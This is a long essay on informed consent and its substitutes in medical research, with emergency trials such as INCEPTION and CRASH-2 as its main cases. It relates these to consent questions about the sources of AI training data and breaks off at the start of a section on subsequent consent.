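# Consent from people who cannot consent, and the ethics of training data sources

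## What does consent do, and who cannot give it?

Informed consent is permission given freely and in advance by someone who understands the proposal and can decide about it. Doctors need it before most invasive treatment, and researchers normally need it before they study people. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to Nazi experiments on concentration camp prisoners, made the subject's voluntary consent an absolute condition of research. Taken literally, that condition would rule out trials on patients in cardiac arrest, who cannot consent.

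Medicine therefore has substitutes for the patient's consent. Researchers may ask a relative, ask the patient afterwards, or ask an ethics committee (the independent body that must approve research on people, called an institutional review board in the United States) to waive the requirement for consent. Developers of AI models face a related problem. They train on text, images and records from enormous numbers of people, few of whom were asked, and it is unclear whether any of medicine's substitutes fits their case.

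### What changes when someone agrees

Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, starts with a borrowed car. A driver who takes a neighbour's car without permission wrongs the neighbour. If the neighbour consents, the driver no longer wrongs them in that way, because they have released the driver from a duty to leave the car alone. Consent removes only that duty, so the trip may still be wrong for other reasons, such as the neighbour's family badly needing the car that week.

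Philosophers disagree about what the neighbour must do to consent. Some think that inwardly waiving the right is enough, while others think the neighbour must also communicate the waiver, or at least try to. Renzo imagines a parent who sees on a security camera that an estranged son is about to take money from the parent's car, and who silently decides to let him have it. Renzo thinks the parent has consented, though he admits that intuitions about the case differ. But he calls the consent defective when the person acting pays no attention to whether the other agrees, and thinks that person then owes the other something, such as an apology, an explanation or compensation. If he is right, someone who uses a writer's work without asking may still owe her something even if she privately approves. A writer who has never thought about the use has not consented to it on any of these views.

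It is harder than it looks to explain why one person's refusal should bind experts who know better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* finds problems with each of seven justifications. If the purpose of consent is to protect people's welfare, doctors should override a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a life-saving transfusion. If the purpose is to protect autonomy, meaning a person's control over their own actions, it is hard to explain why a surgeon who experiments on an anaesthetised patient commits a gross violation, since the experiment doesn't block anything the patient was trying to do. If the purpose is to maintain public trust in doctors, a violation that nobody could ever discover would be harmless.

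Whether studies of anonymised health records need consent depends on which of these justifications we accept. The main danger in such studies is a security breach, a risk few patients can assess. The encyclopedia entry suggests that legal and technical safeguards, with democratic decisions about the remaining risk, may protect patients better than a consent form would. That is a good reason not to require consent if its purpose is protection, but if people should have the last word over what is theirs, no amount of security makes up for not asking them.

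### The conditions of valid consent

Consent first requires capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. Hawkins and Charland (2008) note in *Decision-Making Capacity* that the law in many Western jurisdictions presumes that adults have capacity. Capacity is specific to the decision, so someone with early dementia may be unable to weigh two kinds of chemotherapy but able to decide who should visit on Sunday.

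The person also needs information. In 1979 a US national commission published the Belmont Report (full text in *Read the Belmont Report*, from the US health department, HHS). The commission thought research participants need to be told more than patients usually are, because they take on risks that their own care does not require. It proposed telling them enough for a "reasonable volunteer" to decide whether to help advance knowledge at all. But people do not always understand what they are told. Many trial participants do not grasp that they may receive a placebo, or that the trial exists to produce knowledge and may not benefit them. Some philosophers hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough for valid consent, while others require actual understanding.

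Consent must also be free of pressure. The Belmont commission distinguished coercion, a threat of harm, from undue influence, the offer of an excessive or improper reward. Neither description quite fits a poor patient who can get an expensive drug only by joining a risky trial. Some ethicists say such a patient has no real choice, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same is true of a rich patient whose only life-saving drug is unpleasant, and nobody thinks it wrong to treat her.

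Finally, the person must be able to withdraw. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, last amended October 2024), the best-known international code for medical research, requires researchers to tell participants that they can leave at any time without reprisal. Researchers can easily honour this during a trial of weekly injections, because they can stop the injections. It is much less clear what withdrawing means once the researchers have only data.

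### Three situations that are easy to confuse

Some people are **unable to decide**, including the unconscious, people with advanced dementia, young children and the dead. For example, a woman with advanced dementia cannot decide whether to get a flu vaccination, so her daughter has to decide for her. A politer request or a clearer leaflet would not enable the woman to decide. It may be possible to ask some of these people later, since an unconscious patient may wake and a child will grow up. For the dead, the only guide is what they said or wrote while alive.

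Other people **could decide but were never asked**. Suppose a man posts his plum cake recipe online and a publisher prints it in a cookbook without writing to him. The publisher may have had ten thousand recipes and no addresses, but that does not make the man unable to consent. Substitutes for consent designed for people who lack capacity therefore do not automatically apply to him. His sister, for example, has no authority to agree for him while he is able to answer. In medical research, the World Medical Association allows a doctor to consult a capable adult's family or community, but not to enrol that adult without his or her own agreement.

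There are also questions of consent that **no single person can settle**, because the data concerns a group. A woman who sends her saliva to an ancestry company agrees only for herself, but the result also contains information about her brother. If he objects, neither her consent nor his objection settles the question. The difficulty grows when the group is a whole people with its own institutions. The claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about them is called Indigenous data sovereignty.

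A single source can raise all three problems. An old internet forum for speakers of a small language might contain posts by living adults, by children and by people who have since died, along with stories that the community regards as belonging to all its members.

### The substitutes

| Substitute | Who decides | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | The person, while still able | Before losing capacity | A living will |
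| Proxy | Someone entitled to decide for the person | Before the act, while the person lacks capacity | A daughter decides for a father with dementia |
| Deferred | Researchers enrol first; the person or a proxy then decides about continuing and about the data | After enrolment | A trial in cardiac arrest |
| Waived | An ethics committee, under set conditions | Before the research | A study of old hospital records |
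| Opt-out | The person, by objecting; silence counts as permission | Whenever the person learns of the use and can still object | Organ donation by default |
| Collective | A group, through its own institutions or a body that represents it | Usually before the use, and again if the use changes | A tribal council rules on a genetic study of its members |

Only an advance decision is full consent, and even then the person had to guess what the circumstances would be. Deferred consent is most contested in emergency trials, for which the United States has a special federal rule.

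Defenders of opt-out arrangements often appeal to "presumed consent", which can mean two things. It can mean that the silent person has presumably agreed. Critics call that a fiction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that a man does not consent to organ donation merely by carrying no card forbidding it. The phrase can also mean that the person would presumably agree if asked, which is a prediction and may well be true. Defenders can also set consent aside and argue that saving the recipient's life matters more than a small harm to the dead donor. This is at least candid, but they have to show that the benefit is large and the harm small.

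### How a proxy should decide

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out two legal standards. Under **substituted judgment**, the proxy works out what the person would have chosen in these circumstances if able, based on respect for autonomy. Under the **best interests** standard, the proxy chooses what would be good for the person, based on beneficence, the duty to benefit people and spare them harm.

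On the orthodox view, a proxy first follows any instructions the person left. Without instructions, the proxy uses substituted judgment, reconstructing the person's choice from past decisions and values. If that is impossible, the proxy decides by the person's best interests. So substituted judgment suits people who used to have capacity, and best interests is the only option for someone who never had it, such as an infant. The line between the two is less sharp in practice. A child who cannot weigh two treatments may still love painting, and a proxy who cares about her interests will consider which treatment lets her keep painting.

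Predicting another person's choice is difficult. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review of studies of end-of-life treatment, found that proxies correctly predicted patients' preferences about 68% of the time. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right 50% of the time. This error rate weakens the claim that a proxy preserves the patient's autonomy, although a relative who guesses wrong may still protect the patient better than a stranger would.

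Sometimes the standards conflict even when the proxy has all the relevant facts. A woman who prizes her intellect might write that nobody should prolong her life if she develops dementia, then develop it, forget that conviction, and enjoy music and her garden. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the earlier self has authority because only she was capable of autonomy. Agnieszka Jaworska replied that a patient who can still value things, such as her ties to her family, has present interests that the proxy must serve. They seem to me to disagree about what a person is, and better prediction would not settle that.

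### Belmont and Helsinki on people who cannot consent

The Belmont Report addresses both concerns with one principle, respect for persons, which requires researchers to treat individuals as autonomous agents and to protect people whose autonomy is diminished. These requirements can conflict for prisoners, who should have the chance to volunteer for research but can easily be pressured into it in prison. The Belmont Report calls this a dilemma and leaves it unresolved. For people with very limited understanding, it asks researchers to offer whatever choice the person can manage, and to seek permission from a third party who understands the person's situation and can watch the research and withdraw the person from it. Researchers should also honour the person's objections, unless the research offers a therapy unavailable elsewhere.

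In the 2024 Declaration of Helsinki the World Medical Association turned similar ideas into conditions:

- A legally authorised representative must consent, taking account of preferences and values the person has expressed.
- The research must be likely to benefit the person, or else carry only minimal risk and burden.
- It must also respond to the health needs of the group the person belongs to, and the group must stand to gain from the results.
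- If the person can express agreement or refusal, researchers must seek the agreement and should respect the refusal. The paragraph has no exception like Belmont's.

The association adds that patients who are physically or mentally incapable of consenting, such as the unconscious, may be studied only if the condition preventing consent is a necessary characteristic of the group under study. Under this rule, unconscious patients could join a trial of coma treatments but not a trial of a hay fever tablet. If no representative is available and the research cannot wait, it may begin without consent if the protocol gives the reasons and an ethics committee has approved the study. Researchers must then, as soon as possible, obtain consent to continue from a representative or the recovered patient.

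A separate paragraph on stored data requires researchers to obtain consent for collecting, processing and storing identifiable or re-identifiable data, and for any foreseeable secondary use, meaning use for a purpose other than the original one. An ethics committee must approve and monitor databases intended for many indefinite uses. Where consent is "impossible or impracticable", secondary research may go ahead only after a committee has approved it. The same rule therefore covers two of the situations above, research on data from the dead, whom it is impossible to ask, and on data from ten thousand living people, whom it is impracticable to ask.

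The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024) lists artificial intelligence, machine learning, genetic data and the risk of re-identification as reasons for rewriting the paragraph. According to the working group, the new wording covers data from research participants but not existing electronic health records. An earlier draft restated people's right to withdraw consent for storage where possible, but acknowledged that some data cannot legally or practically be removed. After public comments, the group dropped that passage and referred readers to a companion code.

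That code, the *WMA Declaration of Taipei on Ethical Considerations regarding Health Databases and Biobanks*, allows people to consent to indefinite uses only if they have been adequately informed about matters such as the database's purpose and risks. It covers research and every other use except an individual's own treatment. The association explains in its introduction to the code that it expected the major risks to come from commercial, administrative or political use. It has been revising the code since April 2025, and the programme of its *Fourth Open Expert Meeting* (2026) included sessions on opt-out and on safeguards other than consent. Neither code was written for a company that collects general text from the web.

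### How a model is trained

A large language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict how a text continues. The weights start as random values, and training adjusts them in two main stages.

In **pretraining**, developers gather web pages, books, computer code and other text, filter it, remove many duplicates and split the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program then computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 if *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 if *p* is 0.01. The program adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this process across trillions of tokens.

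During training, each passage makes small changes to many of the model's weights, on top of the changes from every other passage. Training does not file documents under their authors' names, but if a passage occurs often enough, the model may be able to reproduce it word for word. The model learns whatever helps with prediction, including grammar, facts, and which opinions tend to go with which ways of talking. If outsiders wrote most of the available text about some people, the model mostly learns how outsiders describe them.

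A model fresh from pretraining mostly continues text, so it may respond to a question with five more questions. **Post-training** shapes how it behaves. Developers train it on example conversations written by people or other models. They also have people or models compare its answers, and use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that highly scored answers become more likely. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer directly. Post-training usually uses far less human-written text than pretraining, but developers choose that text to influence behaviour, so a few hundred people who write examples or judge answers can have a disproportionate effect.

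Data sources therefore matter at both stages, but in different ways. A paid rater has at least been asked to do the work, while the author of a web page usually has not. If that author later objects, the developer can delete the page from the collection, but this does not change the weights of a model already trained on it.

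## When may doctors study an emergency patient before anyone has agreed?

Someone in cardiac arrest cannot agree to join a trial, and by the time a relative reaches the hospital, the treatment has usually worked or failed. Other emergencies pose a similar problem. *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting* (Fitzpatrick, Wood and Shepherd, 2022) cites a British intensive care trial in which only 2.6% of participants could consent before researchers assigned them to a treatment.

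If researchers must always get consent first, they can study only the few patients who are awake or have a relative beside them. Doctors still have to treat everyone else, often with methods that nobody has tested properly. In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that much of standard resuscitation care had never gone through adequate trials.

### How American emergency research stopped and restarted

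For years American resuscitation researchers used deferred consent, enrolling patients first and asking afterwards. *Research Without Consent* (Biros, 2003) describes how that ended. In 1992 the press described government experiments of the 1940s and 1950s that had exposed patients to radiation without their knowledge, and President Clinton ordered federal agencies to re-examine their consent rules. In April 1993 the FDA closed a trial of a new resuscitation technique that had been enrolling patients for more than a year, partly because it used deferred consent. Biros thinks a case at the University of Nebraska most likely triggered the wider shutdown. The university's ethics committee had approved a drug trial for severe head injury because researchers had almost no chance of finding a relative in time, and the FDA questioned whether this was legal.

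On 12 August 1993 HHS told US research institutions that "deferred consent" or "ratification" did not count as informed consent under federal regulations. Except in some studies of public benefit programmes, an ethics committee could waive consent only if the research carried no more than minimal risk, which ruled out most trials of treatments for dying patients. HHS was right about the definition, because consent has to come before the act, even if later agreement has some value. But the letter shut down almost all American resuscitation research.

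One of the stalled studies was a trial of cooling patients after severe head injury. In the pilot studies, researchers had tried to get permission from relatives. Biros reports that this excluded many minority patients because their families and friends had no telephone. In July 1995 the health secretary, Donna Shalala, granted this one trial a waiver, on condition that the researchers first consult the community.

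The FDA proposed a general rule that September and received about 90 comments, 16 of them opposed. Some opponents cited the radiation experiments and Nazi Germany. In *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996), the FDA replied that under the Belmont Report, the protection owed to people with diminished autonomy depends on the risk of harm and the likelihood of benefit. The agency added that doctors routinely treat unconscious people without their consent. This argument is weaker, because a doctor chooses a treatment for the patient's sake, while a trial assigns it by chance. The rule therefore needed safeguards that ordinary emergency care does not have. It took effect in November 1996, 39 months after the HHS letter, and HHS adopted a parallel waiver with similar conditions.

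### The conditions of the 1996 rule

Section 50.24 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, allows an ethics committee to approve a trial without requiring every participant's consent. For example, paramedics might seek approval to test a new drug on people whose hearts have stopped. The committee must find and document that the trial meets every condition in the rule, and a doctor who isn't involved in the trial must agree.

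**The situation must be life-threatening, and existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory.** Cardiac arrest easily qualifies, but severe pain doesn't. *Exception from Informed Consent and Waiver of Informed Consent* (Casey, Semler and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial comparing two painkillers for injured people on the way to hospital. After the FDA raised this point, the researchers restricted the trial to patients who were also in the early stages of shock, which excluded most of the people who receive painkillers in ambulances. A trial must also be necessary to find out whether the treatment is safe and effective.

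**Consent must be infeasible** for three reasons, all of which must apply. The patients' condition prevents them from consenting, the treatment has to begin before a legally authorised representative could consent for them, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely participants in advance. A trial on people whose hearts stop during planned surgery would probably fail on the last point, because the surgeon could have asked them the day before. Separately, the trial must be impracticable without the exception.

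**The research must offer participants the prospect of direct benefit.** Animal studies and other earlier evidence must suggest that the drug could help them, and its risks must be reasonable given how dangerous the condition is and what standard treatment offers. Half of the patients may still be given a placebo, because every patient has a chance, at enrolment, of receiving the drug and benefiting from it.

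**Researchers must try to reach relatives.** They have to define the therapeutic window, the period in which the treatment could still work, and commit to trying to contact the patient's legal representative within it. If a drug must be given within an hour and the patient's wife arrives after ten minutes, before it has been given, they should ask for her consent if that is feasible. If no legal representative is reasonably available, they should try to find another family member, such as an adult brother, and ask whether he objects. He can refuse on the patient's behalf even if he has no legal authority to consent.

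**The researchers must consult and inform the public.** Before the trial, they or the ethics committee consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and where its participants will come from. The researchers also publish the plan, with its risks and expected benefits, and later the results. The ethics committee, not the community, makes the decision, although the FDA accepts that a committee may conclude that its community should not take part. When the rule was proposed, the Indian Health Service, which provides health care to Native Americans, objected that waiving consent is unjust where many people would refuse if asked.

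**An independent committee must monitor the data**, so that people other than the researchers oversee the trial while it runs.

**Researchers must tell the patient afterwards.** As soon as feasible, they must tell the patient about the enrolment and the right to leave without penalty. If they can't tell the patient, they must tell a representative or family member. A separate FDA rule governs data already collected from people who leave. If a relative is told first and the patient then recovers, researchers must tell the patient too. If the patient dies before researchers reach anyone, they should still inform the family if they can.

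The rule also includes a safeguard against shopping around for a lenient committee. A committee that rejects a trial under it must give its reasons in writing, and the company or institution behind the trial must pass them to the FDA and to any other committee reviewing substantially the same study.

### Consultation in practice

*Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes how six American hospitals met the public conditions. The trial, known as RSI, compared ketamine and etomidate, two sedatives that doctors commonly give before putting a breathing tube into a critically ill patient. The researchers questioned 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms and held nine small panels with 82 people and nine town hall meetings with 156. They used what they heard to revise documents and train the staff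 who would approach families, but they did not count the changes. At a panel for Black residents, participants asked researchers to actively work to earn their trust, given the history of research abuses against Black Americans.

About 92% of the people surveyed "agreed with or were indifferent to" a trial without consent, but this figure does not show how many approved. It is also unclear whether these were the right people to ask. *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* (2024) points out that the rule defines the community by both place and medical condition, and that a large part of the population may be at risk of an emergency.

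Publicity is supposed to give people a chance to refuse. In 1996 the FDA encouraged researchers to consider medical bracelets recording a refusal, and the RSI website explained how to get one. But a bracelet only helps people who know about the trial. *Key stakeholder perceptions about consent to participate in acute illness research* (Gobat, Gal and colleagues, 2015) cites two surveys in which 5% and 8% of emergency department patients knew of current trials under such a waiver. In a trial of seizure drugs, only 2 of 61 participants and relatives had heard of the study before enrolment. Those figures predate the RSI trial by years. Its advertisements got more than 1.2 million views for $8,291, but at the five hospitals that reported clicks, only about 1.4% of viewers followed the link. A missing bracelet is therefore very weak evidence that an unconscious patient would have agreed. *A Scoping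 Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research* (2026) still recommends clear and accessible ways to opt out, such as bracelets or online registries.

Casey and colleagues argue that the rule has become too expensive for trials that compare treatments already in common use. Researchers registered only 41 randomised trials under it in its first 20 years. Casey's network ran the RSI trial under the emergency rule and the PREOXI trial under the waiver for minimal-risk research. PREOXI compared two ways of giving oxygen before doctors insert a breathing tube.

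| | PREOXI | RSI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal route | Minimal-risk waiver | Emergency exception |
| Patients | 1,301 | 2,365 |
| Sites | 24 | 6 hospitals |
| From finished protocol to last patient | About 2 years | About 7 years |
| Approximate cost | $1.5 million | $9 million |

Hardly anyone withdrew from either trial. The RSI researchers also had to wait for two rounds of funding, so the rule does not explain the whole difference in time, though they say they needed the extra money to comply with the rule. Consultation was fairly cheap, at about $19,000 per hospital. Having research staff available day and night to inform patients and families was a larger burden, and it kept smaller and rural hospitals out of the trial.

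Whether trials like RSI could use the less demanding route depends on what counts as a risk of research. Some bioethicists say that if a patient would get one of two standard drugs anyway, and the choice depends on hospital habit, choosing at random adds almost no risk. The federal Office for Human Research Protections took the opposite view in draft guidance from 2014, counting the risks of the treatments under comparison as risks of the research. PREOXI shows why people disagree. The assignment mattered a great deal to patients because one method halved the risk of dangerously low oxygen, but nobody knew beforehand which method was better. It seems more reasonable to compare a participant's expected risk with the risk of ordinary care, and by that measure PREOXI added very little risk.

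Still, a patient may want a say even when the risk is low. At a 2024 workshop, researchers and regulators discussed possible criteria for such waivers. One was that a reasonable patient would have no meaningful preference between the treatments, and another was that the doctor could override the assignment at any time.

### Deferred consent in Europe and Canada

Under deferred consent, researchers must get consent afterwards. The American rule requires them only to inform the patient and allow withdrawal, so a patient who says nothing stays in the trial. The difference is smaller in practice, because American researchers usually also ask for consent later, according to Gobat and colleagues. But only the American rule requires researchers to consult the public first.

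The European Union's 2001 directive on clinical trials required a representative's consent before researchers enrolled anyone who lacked capacity, with no exception for emergencies. About half of the member states allowed deferred consent in national law anyway. In 2014 the EU adopted Regulation 536/2014 to replace these inconsistent rules. As Gobat and colleagues described it in 2015, Article 35 of the regulation permits deferred consent in emergency trials under certain conditions and binds every member state.

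Britain changed its own law in 2006 for adults and in 2008 for children. Gamble, Nadel and colleagues (2012), in *What Parents of Children Who Have Received Emergency Care Think*, list four conditions:

- The patient needs treatment urgently.
- The trial also requires urgent action.
- It is not reasonably practicable to obtain consent beforehand.
- An ethics committee has approved the procedure.

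This is much shorter than the American list, and it leaves far more to the committee's judgement.

Canada also permitted deferred consent as of a 2022 review by Fitzpatrick and colleagues. A survey of 240 Canadian survivors of critical illness suggests that patients value being asked, even after they have been enrolled. For a low-risk trial with no relative available, 77% preferred deferred consent and 23% a waiver. If a relative was available, most wanted that person to decide beforehand.

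If a patient dies before anyone can ask for consent, researchers in the Netherlands may still use the data under a waiver.

### The INCEPTION trial and the patients who died first

The Dutch INCEPTION trial studied people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and had not restarted with ordinary resuscitation. It compared continued conventional resuscitation with a machine that takes over the circulation by pumping blood out of the body, adding oxygen and returning it. The researchers assigned patients at random and, as soon as they could, asked for consent to use the data. If a patient died before then, they told the family about the trial and gave them a letter.

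Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent*, followed up the patients and families at seven of the ten hospitals, which had enrolled 88 patients. Of these, 57 had died before anyone could consent, so the researchers had used their data under the waiver. Relatives had given permission for the other 31. A year later, 17 of those 31 were alive with a good neurological outcome, and all 17 had agreed to the use of their data.

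If the researchers had dropped those 57, good survival would have appeared to be 17 out of 31, or 55%, instead of the true 17 out of 88, or 19%. In general, if a fraction *s* of all patients survives and a fraction *d* dies before anyone can be asked, dropping the early deaths raises apparent survival to *s*/(1 − *d*).

The error would not cancel out when researchers compare the two treatments, because *d* may differ between them. In the full data, 11 of 49 patients assigned to the machine survived with a good outcome (22%), as did 6 of 39 assigned to conventional resuscitation (15%). Most patients in the conventional group died early, in the emergency department. Suppose 30 of the 57 unasked patients were in the conventional group and 27 in the machine group. Without them, the results would be 11 of 22 for the machine (50%) and 6 of 9 for conventional resuscitation (67%). The machine would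 now appear to do worse, and doctors who trusted the result would choose the wrong treatment.

Refusals can cause the same bias if families whose relative did badly refuse more often. Asking relatives in advance can cause a similar bias, as happened in the American cooling trial with patients whose families had no telephone. This is a strong reason to include patients who died, since a misleading trial would put future patients at risk and waste what the participants went through. The families of those who died may still have a claim to be told.

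### What the INCEPTION survey can establish

Eussen and colleagues sent questionnaires to 38 people between March 2024 and January 2025, and 32 replied. Of these, 26 agreed that it had been appropriate to include the patient in this way, 3 disagreed and the rest were neutral. Their conclusion that the survey "confirms the acceptability" of deferred and waived consent in dangerous emergency research is too strong.

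The 38 people came from a pool of 105 survivors and relatives whose views the survey was meant to capture. Three survivors were too unwell to fill in the questionnaire. The largest gap is among families of patients who had died before anyone could ask for consent. The researchers had to approach these families through the patient's family doctor, and often had no current contact details. They reached 8 of the 57, and 2 objected.

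Two out of eight is 25%, but the sample is so small that a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 65%, even if the eight had been chosen at random. They were not, since some relatives had declined to take part. Without any assumption about the missing families, the number of objectors among the 57 could be from 2 to 51. Because the numbers are so small, the lack of a statistically significant difference between the groups of respondents is also not evidence that the groups agreed.

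Most of the other respondents had already agreed to the trial and to follow-up research, so it would have been surprising if many of them had disapproved. They were also answering more than four years after the event, and 7 of the 32 did not recall knowing that the patient had been in a trial. One widow remembered that the staff had told her, "but it didn't really register", because her husband had already died.

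The survey does show that approval is common among the people who could be reached, including some bereaved families whom nobody had asked, even though the treatment was invasive and had a high death rate. It cannot show whether the 57 patients who died would have agreed. The responses also show that a letter handed over on the day of a death may not inform anyone. Four respondents said that later conversations with doctors and researchers had helped them understand the trial, and such conversations would be easy to offer routinely.

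### How attitudes change with risk and between groups

Fitzpatrick and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of deferred consent in adults and found that most patients and members of the public accepted it. Acceptance varied greatly, partly because researchers asked about it in different ways.

In every study that varied the risk in a hypothetical trial, acceptance fell as the risk rose. In one survey, 92% of respondents said they would join an emergency study with minimal risk, but only 67% would join one with moderate risk. Real trials seem to follow the same pattern. Fitzpatrick and colleagues report acceptance rates of 73% to 96% for three low-risk studies. But in ESCAPE, a trial of removing clots from the brains of stroke patients, 78% of participants opposed the enrolment process.

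These real trials are hard to compare. The 96% comes from a trial of blood sugar targets, and according to Gobat and colleagues it was the share of participants who would have consented if asked beforehand. Someone who would have consented may still object to not being asked. The ESCAPE survey had only about thirty respondents, and a later study of stroke trials, cited by Eussen and colleagues, found that 87% accepted deferred consent. INCEPTION was also risky, yet most of its respondents approved. Eussen and colleagues suggest that people tolerate a dangerous experiment more readily when standard care is likely to fail, which would explain why risk alone does not predict whether they approve.

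Many people who approve have also misunderstood what they are approving. Patients often assume that doctors in a trial choose the best treatment for them, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues report that approval dropped considerably once researchers made clear that treatment was assigned at random. In the seizure drug trial that few participants had heard of, about half of respondents did not understand randomisation. A high approval rate is less reassuring if nobody checked what respondents understood.

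Gobat and colleagues reviewed 52 studies and found that people are more willing to take part in emergency research without prior consent than to endorse it in general. In one American survey, 34% endorsed enrolling patients without prior consent, but 70% would be willing to take part themselves. Gobat and colleagues think respondents may be willing to volunteer themselves but want to protect other people's rights. The gap could also arise if respondents mistakenly hope that taking part would get them better treatment. When the question described a new treatment, the share willing to take part fell to 49%.

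The groups that disagree most sharply are researchers and the people who regulate them. Of 98 Canadian researchers asked about a hypothetical low-risk trial of a single dose of a drug, 43% found deferred consent acceptable, compared with only 8% of 52 ethics committee members. The figures for a full waiver were 22% and 4%. Researchers have an interest in finishing their studies, so we should not simply take their side. But the committee members were much more cautious than most patients in other surveys, which is a problem if they believe they are expressing what patients want.

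Patients and relatives also differ in their views on research. In a Swiss study, 59% to 86% of patients accepted deferred consent for a non-invasive study, compared with 52% to 68% of relatives. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that patients were more willing to take part to advance medical knowledge, while relatives thought more about the benefit to the patient. Relatives who follow the patient's values may therefore have to say yes more readily than they otherwise would.

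Findings on age and ethnicity conflict. In one seizure trial, Black participants were generally as accepting of their enrolment as others, but less accepting when the interviewer stressed that nobody had asked them beforehand. In another study, "non-white" participants were more likely to prefer not having to sign a form. Nearly all the studies had mostly white participants, so the averages may hide stronger objections in minority communities.

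Gamble and colleagues asked British families whose children had had meningitis or blood poisoning about a proposed trial of two commonly used emergency fluids. About two thirds were willing for their child to take part without an explanation beforehand. They then described a child who died in the emergency department before anyone could mention the trial. Twelve of 18 bereaved parents disagreed that it would be better never to tell the family, compared with 18 of 49 parents whose children had recovered. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, and only 31% of the families contacted replied. Still, it suggests that people who imagine a bereavement may be too quick to assume that silence is kinder. Some bereaved parents did want silence, five of them strongly, so using the same procedure for every family would hurt some of them.

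### The case that asking first can kill

The argument so far for enrolling patients without consent has been that asking is impossible. Ian Roberts and colleagues went further in *The Lancet* in 2011, arguing that it can be unethical to seek consent even when the patient is conscious and relatives are present. *Red tape for clinical trial consent can be lethal, experts say* (2011), a summary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, where Roberts works, gives their evidence. In a large trial on severe head injury, treatment began more than an hour later where relatives had to give written consent. Another trial, CRASH-2, tested tranexamic acid in injured patients. The drug reduces bleeding, but it works less well the longer doctors wait to give it. Roberts and colleagues applied the delay from the head injury trial to CRASH-2 and estimated that "consent rituals" had deprived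 about one sixth of the CRASH-2 patients of the chance to benefit.

The estimate combines the average delay of 1.2 hours in the head injury trial with the falling benefit in CRASH-2. It is therefore a calculation of what probably happened, and it would be too high if CRASH-2 hospitals obtained consent faster.

Among the readers who replied, Epstein and Wilson (2011) agreed that consent in an emergency is a ritual that does little for the patient's autonomy. Some evidence supports this. Gobat and colleagues report that in two heart attack trials, only 19% and 28% of participants had read the information sheet. But Epstein and Wilson feared that drug companies would exploit a looser rule, and wanted the research industry to prove itself trustworthy first. Roberts and colleagues answered that protecting patients from bad trials is a job for ethics committees, not for seriously ill people or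 their distressed relatives.

Zutlevics, who chaired a hospital ethics committee in Australia, objected that the argument relies on hindsight. Delaying tranexamic acid looks lethal because the drug turned out to save lives, but the same delay would have protected people if it had been harmful. Roberts and colleagues replied that delay would also obscure a harmful effect. They pointed to steroids, which doctors had given for head injuries outside controlled trials for more than 30 years until a trial showed that the drugs increased deaths.

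Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 20 to 16 in every 100 patients if they receive it within an hour, and does nothing later. If asking for consent delays half of the patients beyond the hour, deaths in the treated group rise to 18 in every 100, and the apparent benefit falls from 4 to 2. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/(difference)², so halving the difference means the trial needs about four times as many. With the original number, the trial might well fail to detect the benefit, and doctors might abandon a drug that works.

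This is a good reply on behalf of future patients, but it only partly answers Zutlevics. If experts are uncertain whether a drug helps or harms, no one could have known at the time that a participant would lose anything by getting it an hour later. The claim that asking for consent kills participants is stronger when the evidence already favours the drug, or when the paperwork also delays ordinary care.

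Druml and Singer, from a Viennese ethics committee, raised a different problem. CRASH-2 could not recruit in Germany because insurers were reluctant to cover patients who had not personally consented. German patients could still benefit from the results, while people in other countries bore the risks of the trial.

The American rule does not go as far as Roberts and colleagues, since it requires researchers to ask a representative whenever that is feasible within the therapeutic window. Asking within the first hour does not reduce the benefit of a drug that works equally well throughout that hour. But if a drug becomes less effective every minute, an ethics committee has to decide how much benefit the patient may lose while staff ask. It could allow staff to ask while they prepare the injection but not to delay it for a signature.

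## Can agreement given afterwards make the earlier act right?

American regulators ruled in 1993 that agreement after enrolment is not informed consent, but it might still matter morally. Suppose a patient wakes up, learns that doctors put her in a trial, and says she doesn't mind. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether her answer can make it true that nobody wronged her.

### From a parent's wager to a theory of consent

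The debate began with children. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), asked what entitles parents to restrict a child for the child's own good. He compared such restrictions to a wager that the child will later see their wisdom, and called the idea "future-oriented consent". The idea limits parents as well as excusing them. A father can expect his daughter to agree one day that he was right to keep her off a railway line, but not that he was right to forbid her all friendships. For adults, Dworkin asked instead which restrictions fully rational people would accept in advance, as insurance against their own lapses.

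Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, based a general theory on actual consent. In her thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), she had argued that we may interfere with people for their own good only if they consent, before or afterwards, or would be disposed to consent once they had the facts and corrected any logical error. Consent was also enough, unless the interferer had obtained it by "warping" the person's preferences or it rested on ignorance or faulty logic. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes a similar condition from her article, under which it is enough that the person is disposed to consent "upon request". This is a large concession for a theory based on actual consent, because nobody has to make the request, so the theory also covers people who never say whether they consent.

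### Consent as not minding

In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) tried to revive the idea that later consent can justify an earlier act, after most philosophers had dismissed it. He argues that whatever gives prior consent its moral force can also be present in consent given afterwards.

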